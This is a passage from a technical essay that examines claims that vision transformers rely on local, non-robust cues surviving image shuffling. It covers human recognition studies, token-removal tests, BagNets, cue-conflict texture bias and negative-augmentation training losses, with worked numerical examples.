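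If the training data come from a setting with $\rho = 0.9$, the two worlds produce exactly the same data. In one world, a model that copies the first number is right 90% of the time in every setting. In the other, the first number is the nuisance, and the same model is always wrong in a setting with $\rho = 0$. A learning algorithm cannot tell the two worlds apart from these data. For the same reason, a person cannot tell from accuracy in a single setting whether a cue that survives shuffling is a nuisance. Both need outside knowledge of the task or data from another setting.

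### Can people recognise the images?

Qin and colleagues appeal to outside knowledge about human perception. They reason that if people can't recognise a shuffled keeshond, then whatever the model is using can't be semantic. They have no human data, but when discussing 24-pixel tiles they assume people would guess at random, with an accuracy of about 0.1%. They also say that their retrained models, which score close to chance on scrambled images, behave "similarly as humans".

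Burgert and colleagues' experiment with 20 participants used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and airplane. In each trial, a small square appeared in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by the photograph for 200 milliseconds and then visual noise to cut off further processing. Participants chose from an alphabetical grid of category names or clicked "not clear". Each person saw only one version of a given photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture from having seen the original.

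The table shows the share of their accuracy on intact images that people and models kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |

The coarse shuffle barely affected people's accuracy, and with the finer one they still kept about three quarters of it after seeing the image for a fifth of a second. The cues that survive at this tile size therefore clearly do indicate the class to humans. All three vision transformers did slightly or considerably worse than the participants, so their accuracy doesn't require cues that people can't use. The basic ResNet50 is the exception.

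The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. Burgert and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, and shuffling an image can easily push the probability of a correct first choice below that. When they took the most probable category as the answer instead, the figures for the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 27.6% to 36.1% for ResNet50 and from 64.7% to 74.8% for ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network. They didn't report the same check for the transformers, but a similar gain would put DeiT and CLIP ahead of people, who would still be far better than chance.

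The study still doesn't fully refute Qin and colleagues, because its broad categories and large tiles make recognition much easier. Someone may see that a shuffled image contains a dog without being able to tell that it is a keeshond. The photographs were also mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, so they probably show clear, typical views. Human accuracy fell by 20 points between the 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 shuffles, and it would presumably fall much further on the 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 grids that Qin and colleagues used. People would probably do better, though, with more than 200 milliseconds to look.

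Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that people and models use the same cues. A person might recognise a dog from its nose while a model recognises it from its fur. But the study does undermine the inference that a jumbled picture contains nothing recognisable. Testing that inference for 32-pixel tiles and a thousand classes would require an experiment with those tiles and classes, preferably with participants who can tell dog breeds apart.

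Even a complete human failure would leave the central question open, because a cue that no human would notice is still semantic if its relation to the label is the same in every setting. This matters most outside everyday photography. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50 models on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial and satellite images, and found that they depended on different cues from models of ordinary photographs:

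- Models of ordinary photographs lost the most accuracy when shuffling disrupted shape.
- Medical models generally depended more on colour. Removing colour caused a substantial loss on most of the datasets, with the exception of chest X-rays, which have none to remove.
- The aerial and satellite models lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers smoothed away fine texture, and they depended less on shape than the models of ordinary photographs did.

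These differences make sense because farmland and residential areas look like textures from above, and doctors use colour when they examine skin or stained tissue. A good satellite model would probably have a high shuffle score. But colour and texture can be nuisances in these fields too. If two clinics photograph skin under different lamps and one of them sees more cancer patients, a model may learn to use the lamp's colour to predict cancer. The shuffle test gives the same kind of result whether the colour or texture is relevant evidence or a nuisance.

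### Sufficiency and reliance

Even if shuffling removed every semantic feature, accuracy on shuffled images would show only that nuisance features are sufficient for a correct answer, not that the model relies on them when the image is intact. A model relies on the grass in an ordinary photograph of a cow if changing the grass but not the cow would change its answer or make it less certain.

Qin and colleagues' figures show that their model also relies on the arrangement of patches. Shuffling 32-pixel tiles, which leaves every patch whole, lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points. This drop equals the share of images that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. So at least 26.3% of all images went from right to wrong, which is nearly a third of those the model got right before shuffling. For these images, the model's correct answer depended on where the patches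 were.

A correct answer on a shuffled image does not show that the arrangement of the patches was irrelevant to the model's answer on the original. Suppose a model chooses between two classes by adding up evidence. For one photograph, the animal's shape contributes 4 points towards the right answer and local detail contributes 3. A softmax turns the total of 7 into a probability of 99.9%. Shuffling removes the 4 points for shape, and the remaining 3 give a probability of 95%. The probability barely changes, although the model has lost more than half of its evidence, including the stronger cue. A model that is highly confident on a shuffled keeshond could therefore still have relied more on shape than on local detail in the original image.

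Showing that a feature is sufficient for a correct answer does not prove that a network relies on it. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two kinds of feature at once on datasets of ordinary photographs. Their convolutional networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only colour. If sufficiency proved reliance, these results would show that the networks rely on shape, which is the opposite of what Qin and colleagues claim.

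A model may also fall back on local cues only when shape is gone, and some of Burgert and colleagues' results fit this description. They compared networks trained from scratch on small datasets with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Those trained from scratch were more sensitive to a light shuffle, but on several datasets they did better under a severe one, by the widest margin on a dataset of flowers. Burgert and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks use texture and colour more as shape degrades. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a network could have used the same mixture of cues all along, but it does show that sensitivity to a light shuffle is a poor guide to how well a network will do under a severe one.

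### The same question in language models

Language researchers have had almost the same argument about natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Alice sat while Bob stood" implies "Alice sat" and contradicts "Bob sat". The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide, yet models trained only on hypotheses do better than chance, because the wording of the hypotheses in the standard datasets is correlated with the correct answers. This does not show that models trained on the full input also ignore the premise.

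Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the context to change the right answer, leaving the misleading hypothesis as it was. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have given the same answer as before. The full-input models could use the new context and override the strong signal in the hypothesis. A model trained on half of the input can only use the giveaways in that half, so its success is weak evidence about how a model with the whole input works.

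That result doesn't hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks, datasets and ways of using language models. Full-input models sometimes did rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data. So whether a model uses the same cues on intact and damaged inputs has to be tested for each model and dataset. The same test design carries over to images. It keeps the suspect cue in place, changes what the rest of the input implies, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

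Two experiments on vision transformers come close to this. In one, Mannes and colleagues swapped position features between patches without changing the pixels. After one swap, the model's answer changed from a chiton, a kind of sea mollusc, to velvet. A single example proves little, but it is what you'd expect from a model that needs the arrangement of patches to recognise an object and otherwise recognises a surface. They also deleted the position features from a supervised ViT-B, which reduced performance by 15 points more than deleting comparable features without position information, so the drop isn't just a reaction to missing activity.

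*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests whether a model can name both pictures in a pair made from the same 16 pieces, such as a wolf and an elephant. Guessing among the nine categories would get both right about 1.2% of the time. A supervised ViT-B/16 got both right in 23.6% of pairs. SigLIP, a model of the same size and design trained on images with captions, did so in 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 76.4% and 75.0%.

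The supervised model can use arrangement when local evidence is inconclusive, but does so badly. SigLIP does much better with the same architecture, so cutting an image into patches can't be what holds the supervised model back. BagNet, a convolutional network that can only see small regions, stayed near chance, so the high scorers were probably not exploiting seams between the pieces. However, the pictures are synthetic paintings with plain textures, and a model that fails on them may do better on photographs.

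### Checks that could identify the nuisance

Vision transformers may still rely on nuisance features in ordinary photographs. To find out whether they do, and on which ones, it helps to leave most of the image intact and change one suspected cue at a time, most simply by removing a region.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k. The researchers ranked each image's patches by a score that reflects how closely their features match the class token, then masked patches from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. The highest-scoring patches mostly showed background. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not lower accuracy and in some cases raised it slightly, by 1.2% for this model. Masking the lowest-scoring patches, which mostly showed the object, lowered accuracy by up to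 60%.

This model therefore doesn't need the background for most images, which is evidence against heavy reliance on backgrounds. But a background may still change the model's answer when it conflicts with the animal, as with a cow on a beach. The slight gain from masking also suggests that some backgrounds were misleading the model.

The result is also a reason not to judge what a model relies on by its internal scores. Someone who mapped these scores would have concluded that the model classifies by background. Qin and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in attention maps. In two of their examples, the model attended to the object but still misclassified it. It classified a cartoon axolotl, a kind of salamander, as a goldfish, apparently because of its colour, and a starfish as an ocarina.

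#### Removing single tokens

A finer version of the masking test removes one patch at a time. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, define the influence of patch $k$ as

$$\zeta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the same probability without that patch. A vision transformer accepts sequences of any length, so the researchers can leave the patch's vector, or token, out of the sequence entirely. They don't have to paint a grey square over it. This avoids a problem with convolutional networks, which need something in every pixel and may react to the grey square itself. In one of the researchers' examples, a ResNet-50 took a partly masked panda for a soccer ball.

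They then compare the influence of patches inside and outside a box that human annotators drew around the object. One index divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. If the most influential patch outside the box lowers the probability by 0.2 and the most influential one inside lowers it by 0.1, the second index is 2. Values above 1 mean the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

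Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, an earlier version of the work, applied both indices to three ViT-B/16 models. One had ordinary supervised training, and the other two, DINO and MAE, had first learned without labels. The researchers left out images in which the box covered nearly everything. On the 26,317 remaining images that all three models got right, the averages were as follows:

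| Model | Average influence, outside ÷ inside | Largest influence, outside ÷ inside |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On average, the object mattered more than its surroundings for every model. But the results varied widely, and for many individual images the most influential patch was outside the box. Some of these patches contained a watermark, a clear nuisance feature. The researchers also tried the method on mammograms and found cases in which a model had given weight to areas outside the breast. The three models have the same architecture, so the differences between them again come from training.

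A high index is only a reason to look more closely. The worst classes for the supervised model were space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls. A space bar is a small part of a photograph that mostly shows a keyboard, and the keyboard is a sensible reason to expect one. For ping-pong balls, the model tended to rely on the players, which is more questionable. Sometimes the annotation was at fault, as in a picture of a rapeseed field where the box covered only a few of the plants. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that "outside the box" is a stand-in for "spurious". Small objects also raise the index based on the largest influence, because they leave many more patches outside the box and so more chances for one of them to have a large effect.

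Removing one patch at a time can also miss the influence of a diffuse background such as grass or snow. If sixty patches of grass all provide the same evidence for "cow", removing one leaves fifty-nine, so the probability hardly changes and each patch appears to have no influence, even if the grass as a whole decides the answer. Real images contain a lot of redundancy. Masking the most influential patch lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.06 on average, and masking the top twenty lowered it by only 0.20. The method is therefore better at finding a compact nuisance such as a watermark than a diffuse one such as a pasture, for which it makes more sense to remove the whole background at once. It also requires 196 extra runs of the model for each image, as well as the annotated boxes.

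#### Replacing textures

Another approach is to replace a cue. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces texture in a study of 25 vision transformers. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to each model's internal features to predict whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. They fitted it on ordinary photographs, then tested it on versions of photographs in which random textures or flat colours filled the object and the background, with the outlines unchanged.

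Most models' predictions lost little accuracy, and several lost none. Those models must be using shape to separate objects from backgrounds, because the original textures were gone. Models trained for object recognition, the kind that Qin and colleagues studied, generally did worse, though DeiT-III was an exception. They did worst on flat colours, but still better than a rule that guesses from a patch's position in the frame.

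These experiments show what information a model's features contain, but not which information the model uses to choose a class. A model could separate a cow perfectly from its background and still classify it by the grass. Testing for this would require changing only one part of the picture and checking the predicted class. If the grass is replaced with sand, the cow stays the same, and the prediction changes, then the model relied on the grass in an otherwise intact photograph. The grass is a nuisance feature because cows sometimes stand on beaches.

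## Training only on scrambled images to test whether the surviving cues are fragile

Relying on local cues is a problem only if those cues stop working when the data changes. To test this, Qin and colleagues trained new models only on scrambled images. Each image kept its original label, so the models had to learn from the cues that survived scrambling. The researchers then tested these models on intact images from the ordinary ImageNet-1k validation set and the three sets with distribution shift.

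The experiment compared a ViT-B/16 trained on shuffled images with a baseline ViT-B/16 trained on intact images, using the same settings for both. The shuffle-trained model scored 79.1% on ImageNet-1k, only 5 points below the baseline. But it fell 17 points below the baseline on ImageNet-R, 12.2 on ImageNet-A and 22.7 on the ImageNet-C images with the heaviest Gaussian noise. The baseline, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored 37.9% on ImageNet-R and 26.7% on ImageNet-A, so the shuffle-trained model lost nearly half of the baseline's accuracy on both.

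Qin and colleagues call the surviving cues "useful but non-robust" because a model that learned only these cues can label most ordinary photographs but does much worse under distribution shift. Each reported loss is the largest for its kind of scramble, so the 5-point and 17-point losses may come from models trained with different tile sizes.

For shuffling, the switch to intact images at test time is fairly mild, because the shuffle could have produced the original arrangement. Training doesn't require the model to learn how tiles fit together, though it can still learn how patches fit together inside a tile. The switch is harsher for infill, since its models never see the middle of the picture during training.

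### Earlier models that ignored arrangement

The 79.1% is less surprising in light of a much older result. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built convolutional networks called BagNets that cannot use the arrangement of an image at all. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that each final feature depends on a square of at most $q \times q$ pixels. If $\phi(x_i)$ is the list of features from square $i$ and $w_c$ holds the learned weights for class $c$, the score for that class is an average over all $N$ squares:

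$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c^\top \phi(x_i)$$

With 33-pixel squares, the network's top five guesses included the right label for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012.

Because the score is a plain average, it is easy to see which squares produced it. Some of the cues were good. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and relied heavily on the eyes and legs of other animals. But they often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because many photos of tench show an angler holding one. Beaks and fingers would both survive a shuffle, so a model trained on shuffled images would learn both.

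A BagNet finds more evidence for "bike" in a picture of five unconnected wheels than in a photograph of a bicycle. A vision transformer can do more with the same pieces because attention combines them. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT-B on ImageNet without position embeddings. It scored 81.2%, only 1.6 points below the 82.8% scored by the same model with learned position embeddings. A model without position embeddings ignores the order of its patches, so training it on intact images is equivalent to training it on images shuffled in 16-pixel tiles.

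The contents of the patches mattered far more. Nguyen and colleagues also rearranged nearly all the pixels, in the same way for every image, before cutting the images into patches, and accuracy fell to 57.6%.

### Harmful cues or missing shape

It is thus well established that models can reach high accuracy without using the arrangement of patches. The evidence against the surviving cues is the accuracy that models trained on scrambled images lose under distribution shift. They may lose accuracy because the local cues mislead them when the data changes, or just because the cues become weaker and a model that never learned global shape has nothing else to use.

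In the two-class example from the previous section, shape contributed 4 points of evidence towards the right answer and local detail contributed 3. Suppose the photograph becomes a cartoon, which keeps the shape but weakens the local evidence to 0.5 points. An ordinary model has 4.5 points and gives the right answer a probability of 99%. A model trained on shuffled images has only the 0.5 points and gives the right answer a probability of 62%. The second model is fragile, but the local evidence still favours the right answer, so the ordinary model would gain nothing by ignoring it.

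Now suppose that the local evidence in the cartoon is misleading and contributes −2 points. The shuffle-trained model gives the right answer a probability of 12%. The ordinary model has 2 points left and gives it 88%, which would rise to 98% if the model ignored local detail. Reliance on local cues is harmful only in this case, but the shuffle-trained model loses accuracy in both cases, so we can't use its drop in accuracy to tell them apart.

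ImageNet-R is also a hard test for any model that doesn't use global shape. Cartoons and other artistic renditions tend to keep an animal's outline but change its surface, which removes much of the local detail the shuffle-trained model learned from. Heavy noise also damages fine detail before outlines. A model trained only on local detail should therefore be expected to lose more accuracy than the baseline on both kinds of image.

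The experiment also examines a new network that must learn from local cues alone. As with the partial-input language models, the results don't show how much an ordinary network relies on those cues.

### Measuring the size of the loss

Qin and colleagues' contrast between a slight loss on ImageNet-1k and a severe one on ImageNet-R depends partly on the choice of scale. Accuracy falls by 5 points on ImageNet-1k and 17 points on ImageNet-R, which are 6% and 45% of the baseline's accuracy on each dataset. But the error rate rises by a slightly larger proportion on ImageNet-1k, where it goes from 15.9% to 20.9% (a 31% increase), than on ImageNet-R, where it goes from 62.1% to about 79.1% (a 27% increase).

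The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers per wrong one) are a fairer measure because they treat successes and errors alike. The odds fall by 28% on ImageNet-1k and by 57% on ImageNet-R. The loss is still about twice as large under distribution shift, so the effect isn't just an artefact of how the loss is calculated.

Whether it has anything to do with scrambling is less clear. Models that are a little worse on ordinary images are often much worse on difficult ones, whatever the reason. Qin and colleagues' own results for models trained on intact images show this pattern:

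| Training images | Pretraining data | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | ImageNet-21k | 84.1 | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| Shuffled only | ImageNet-21k | 79.1 | about 21 | about 14.5 |
| Intact, with Rand-Augment | ImageNet-1k | 79.1 | 23.0 | 7.2 |
| Intact | ImageNet-1k | 77.6 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

(Rand-Augment is a standard recipe of random alterations that leave the class of an image unchanged. The shuffled model's scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are the baseline's scores minus the reported losses.)

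The ordinary model scored 6.5 points lower on ImageNet-1k and 17.6 points lower on ImageNet-R when it was pretrained on the smaller dataset without any scrambling. That is almost the same pattern that Qin and colleagues attribute to non-robust cues. The intact-image model that matches the shuffled one at 79.1% is only about 2 points better on ImageNet-R and is about 7 points worse on ImageNet-A.

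This comparison is confounded because the shuffled model was pretrained on about ten times as much data, and more data tends to improve robustness by itself. With the same data, an intact-image model of equal accuracy might well be more robust than the shuffled one. But in the table, an ordinary model loses as much for an unrelated reason, so it is hard to treat a 17-point loss as a sign of bad cues.

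### The cue-conflict test

Qin and colleagues also checked whether the surviving cues overlap with texture, using a test from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Each test image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined photographs of objects on white backgrounds with pictures of textures from the same 16 categories.

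The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues. If a model names the texture class $n_t$ times and the shape class $n_s$ times, then

$$\text{texture bias} = \frac{n_t}{n_t + n_s}.$$

People chose the texture in 4.1% of these answers, while a standard ResNet-50 chose it in 77.9%. Qin and colleagues report that vision transformers trained only on scrambled images scored 4.9 to 31.1 points higher than the baseline. They conclude that the useful but non-robust cues overlap with texture bias.

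Some overlap is very likely, because shuffling keeps texture and breaks up outlines. But the images don't separate texture from shape cleanly. Burgert and colleagues point out that the "texture" in them also carries colour and pieces of local shape. Geirhos and colleagues had partly acknowledged this. For man-made objects they used pictures of many copies side by side, so their bottle "texture" contains many recognisable bottle shapes. A model that answers "bottle" may be responding to the outline of a bottle.

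Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. The texture class therefore appears almost everywhere in the image, while the shape class appears only in one object's outlines. This probably matters a great deal for a model trained on shuffled tiles, because it has learned to gather local evidence from the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem in a control experiment by filling an object's silhouette with the texture and leaving the background white. The convolutional networks showed less texture bias on those images, although the researchers considered them harder to interpret.

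A more basic difficulty is that the score is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Training on shuffled images could therefore raise a model's texture bias without increasing its use of texture. Suppose a model names the texture in 50% of the images and the shape in 20%, a texture bias of 71%. If the training cuts the shape answers to 5% and leaves the texture answers at 50%, the bias rises to 91%. That increase of about 20 points is well within Qin and colleagues' range.

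Kim and colleagues found such a misleading ratio in practice when they stored networks' weights at lower and lower numerical precision. The cue-conflict score showed a growing preference for shape, but their own test, which measures sensitivity to shape and texture using separate images for each, showed that the networks were becoming less sensitive to both.

Greater texture bias also doesn't necessarily mean greater fragility. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions? (2021)* compares networks that all scored about 70% on clean images. One had a stronger shape bias than a network trained on stylized images, but was less accurate on corrupted images. So even if training on scrambled images makes models rely more on texture, this may not be why they fail on ImageNet-C.

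### Controls that could decide

A useful control would be a model trained on both intact and scrambled images, all with their original labels. It could still learn global shape from the intact images, while the scrambled ones would give it more training on local cues. If those cues are harmful, this model should be less robust than one trained for the same time on intact images alone. If training only on scrambled images reduced robustness because global shape was missing, most of that loss should disappear. Finding no difference between the control and the intact-only model would be harder to interpret, because the control might learn to recognize scrambled images and process them separately.

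Geirhos and colleagues' work with Stylized ImageNet, in which shape is the main cue, is a good precedent. On ImageNet-C, where lower error scores are better, a ResNet-50 scored 76.7 when trained on ordinary images, 77.3 when trained only on stylized images, and 69.3 when trained on both. The stylized-only network also lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Adding stylized images to ordinary training improved robustness considerably, but the stylized-only results alone might have suggested that shape is a poor cue.

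There is also some evidence of this kind for texture. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training (2020)* compares convolutional networks on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet classes. An ordinary network scored 23.8%, one trained to favour texture scored 24.3%, one trained to favour shape scored 27.9%, and one trained on both cues scored 28.4%. The texture-trained network did no worse than the ordinary one, even though sketches have little natural texture, which suggests that learning more about texture is not harmful in itself.

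Another control is a baseline with the same pretraining data and the same accuracy on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues could, for instance, train a model on intact images from ImageNet-21k and stop when it reaches 79.1% accuracy. If the shuffled model still did much worse on ImageNet-R, its general weakness could not explain the gap. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer? (2026)* makes a similar comparison of the robustness of vision transformers at matched accuracy, and finds that changing the structure of their attention does not bring a corresponding change in robustness.

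A matched baseline would show whether shuffled training makes a model unusually fragile, but not whether local cues hurt a model that has also learned global shape. To test that, the researchers would have to train on intact images, discourage the model from using the surviving cues, and see whether it does better under distribution shift. In the cartoon example, discouraging those cues would help if local detail contributed −2 points and hurt if it contributed 0.5.

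## Training objectives that separate original and scrambled images

Qin and colleagues discourage the surviving cues while still training on intact images. At each step, the model processes a batch $\mathbb{B}$ of intact images with their usual labels and a second batch $\tilde{\mathbb{B}}$ that holds a scrambled copy of each. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\mathbb{B}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{neg}(\mathbb{B}, \tilde{\mathbb{B}}).$$

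The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right class. The second term depends on the scrambled copies, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Qin and colleagues call this use of scrambled copies negative augmentation. Ordinary, or positive, augmentation alters an image without changing its class and trains the model to give the same answer.

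The loss $\mathcal{L}_{neg}$ has three versions. The uniform loss trains the model to assign equal probability to every class when an image is scrambled. The L2 loss pushes apart the model's outputs for an image and its scrambled copy, and the contrastive loss does the same to their internal representations.

### Negative data augmentation

The idea comes from *Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush and colleagues, 2021), which used it mainly to train image generators. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs. The paper gave the discriminator extra fakes, made by shuffling the patches of real photographs. The discriminator then had to learn to reject a dog whose fur looked real but was in the wrong place, and the generator had to produce images with a plausible layout.

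Their theory assumes that the jigsaw negatives never overlap with the real images. Under this assumption, they prove that with unlimited data and model capacity the best generator still reproduces the real images exactly, because rejecting jigsaws never means rejecting a real image. With limited data, the negatives help by ruling out some wrong generators that would otherwise fit the data.

A transformation can improve or worsen an image generator, depending on whether training treats the transformed images as fake or real. Sinha and colleagues measured image quality on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs, using FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The score was 18.64 without augmentation. Jigsaws improved it to 12.61 when used as fakes but worsened it to 98.09 when used as extra real images. Horizontal flips worsened it to 124.32 as fakes and improved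 it to 16.65 as real images, because a mirrored photograph is as plausible as the original.

A negative also has to be close to the real images to be useful. Random noise satisfies the assumption but teaches the model little, since few generators produce noise by mistake. The jigsaws that worked best used a 2 × 2 grid, so each tile keeps a quarter of the picture intact. *CHiP* (2025) trains vision-language models, which answer in text about images, to prefer an original image over an altered, "rejected" one. It reports a similar trade-off, with better results when the rejected image resembles the original, but not when the two are so similar that it is unclear why one should be worse.

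The no-overlap assumption, that scrambled images never resemble intact ones, is doubtful for classifiers of ordinary photographs, since some classes, such as guacamole, look much the same after shuffling. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that the negatives are harmless, because a flexible enough network can produce any output for scrambled images without changing its outputs for intact ones. Negative augmentation reduces reliance on local cues only if the network uses the same features for both kinds of image.

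### The uniform loss

For a scrambled image with predicted probabilities $\tilde p_1, \dots, \tilde p_K$ over $K$ classes, the uniform loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \tilde p_k.$$

This is cross-entropy with a label that gives every class equal weight. The loss reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when every class has probability $1/K$.

Suppose there are three classes and the model's output is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for an intact image and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for its scrambled copy. The uniform loss ignores the intact output. For the scrambled one it is

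$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\log 0.70 + \log 0.20 + \log 0.10) = 1.42,$$

against a minimum of $\log 3 = 1.10$. The gradient with respect to each class score is simply $\tilde p_k - 1/3$, or (0.37, −0.13, −0.23), so a training step lowers the score of the first class and raises the other two. With a thousand classes the minimum is 6.91, so the training loss stays high even when the model does exactly what the loss rewards.

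The earlier two-class example, where shape contributes 4 points of evidence and local detail 3, shows the effect on intact images. The uniform loss is lowest when the model gives the scrambled image a probability of 50%, which it can reach only by giving local detail no weight. Its probability on the intact image then falls slightly, from 99.9% to 98%, but misleading local detail, as in the cartoon, can no longer lower its confidence.

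The same training hurts performance when classes have similar shapes. Two breeds of dog with similar outlines might differ by 0.5 points in shape and 3 in coat pattern. A model that uses both cues gives the right breed a probability of 97%, while one that ignores the coat gives it 62%. The uniform loss penalises both kinds of local evidence equally, because its label is correct only if the scrambled image contains no information about the class. If a beak survives in one tile, the model is justified in confidently answering "bird", but the loss trains it not to.

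A real network also doesn't have to add up evidence this way. It can lower the loss by using local detail only when the arrangement looks normal, or by recognising scrambled images from the seams between tiles.

Outlier exposure uses the same loss to train a classifier to be uncertain about images from outside its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure was worse than one trained without it at classifying images of familiar classes when their appearance had changed. The paper argues that training a model to be uncertain about a large set of inputs can also make it uncertain about images it should recognise. Training on scrambled copies carries the same risk, since a cartoon dog might resemble a scrambled photograph of a dog more than an intact one. But Qin and colleagues report small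 gains on most of their shifted test sets, so the harm isn't inevitable.

### The L2 loss

The L2 loss compares the two outputs directly. If $p$ is the list of probabilities for the intact image and $\tilde p$ the list for the scrambled copy, the loss is

$$-\lVert p - \tilde p \rVert_2 = -\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (p_k - \tilde p_k)^2}.$$

Lowering the loss increases the distance because of the minus sign. In the example, the differences are 0.20, −0.15 and −0.05, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0025} = 0.255$.

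The L2 loss and the uniform loss update the model differently. The table keeps the model's output for the intact image at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and varies its output for the scrambled image.

| Scrambled output | Uniform loss (lower is better) | Distance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 1.42 | 0.255 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.10 | 0.694 |
| (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | 2.62 | 1.266 |

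The uniform loss is lowest when the model gives every class equal probability on the scrambled copy. The L2 loss rewards distance between the model's outputs on the intact image and the copy, so it favors a confident prediction of a different class over an uncertain one. The distance reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ only when each output puts all its probability on a single class and the two classes differ. If the model puts all its probability on one of a thousand classes for the intact image and spreads it evenly for the copy, the distance is only about 1.00.

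Training with the L2 loss may stall before the model confidently assigns scrambled images to wrong classes. The gradient on each class score is proportional to that class's probability, so it becomes very small when the output is even over a thousand classes and each probability is about 0.001. Qin and colleagues found that all three losses brought accuracy on scrambled images close to chance, but this doesn't show whether the L2 loss left the model undecided or confident in wrong classes, because accuracy would be close to zero either way. The average confidence on scrambled images would distinguish the two.

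Training can also increase the distance by changing the output on the intact image. If the model is right about the intact image, this usually makes it more confident, which also lowers the cross-entropy loss. But suppose the model gives the right class a probability of 0.20 on the intact image and 0.70 on the scrambled copy. The L2 loss then pushes the 0.20 lower, which raises the cross-entropy loss. Such cases are probably uncommon, since scrambling usually makes answers worse, but the formula doesn't exclude them.

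#### Distances without a ceiling

Qin and colleagues measured the distance between class probabilities because training became numerically unstable when they used the raw class scores. The distance between two sets of probabilities is at most $\sqrt{2}$, whereas the distance between raw scores can grow without limit.

Recent work on vision-language models has met a similar problem. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, wanted models to look at the picture instead of guessing from the question. They masked a large share of the image's patches, typically 60%, and trained the model so that its output with the full image differed from its output with the masked one. Their measure of difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

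$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{\tilde p_k}.$$

The KL divergence is 0.12 for the three-class example. If the second output gave the first class a probability of 0.001 and split the rest evenly, the divergence would be 5.9. With a probability of 0.000001, it would be 12.1. The divergence has no maximum, so a model trained to increase it can keep lowering its loss by shrinking one probability.

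With a weight of 0.02 on the divergence, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 49.9% on a set of visual reasoning tests, compared with 47.9% without the divergence. With a weight of 0.04, its training collapsed and the average fell to 34.4%. A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed at 0.02 and began to produce words unrelated to the problem. Penalizing the entropy, or uncertainty, of both outputs worked best against the collapse. The uniform loss does the opposite, making the output for the damaged image as uncertain as possible.

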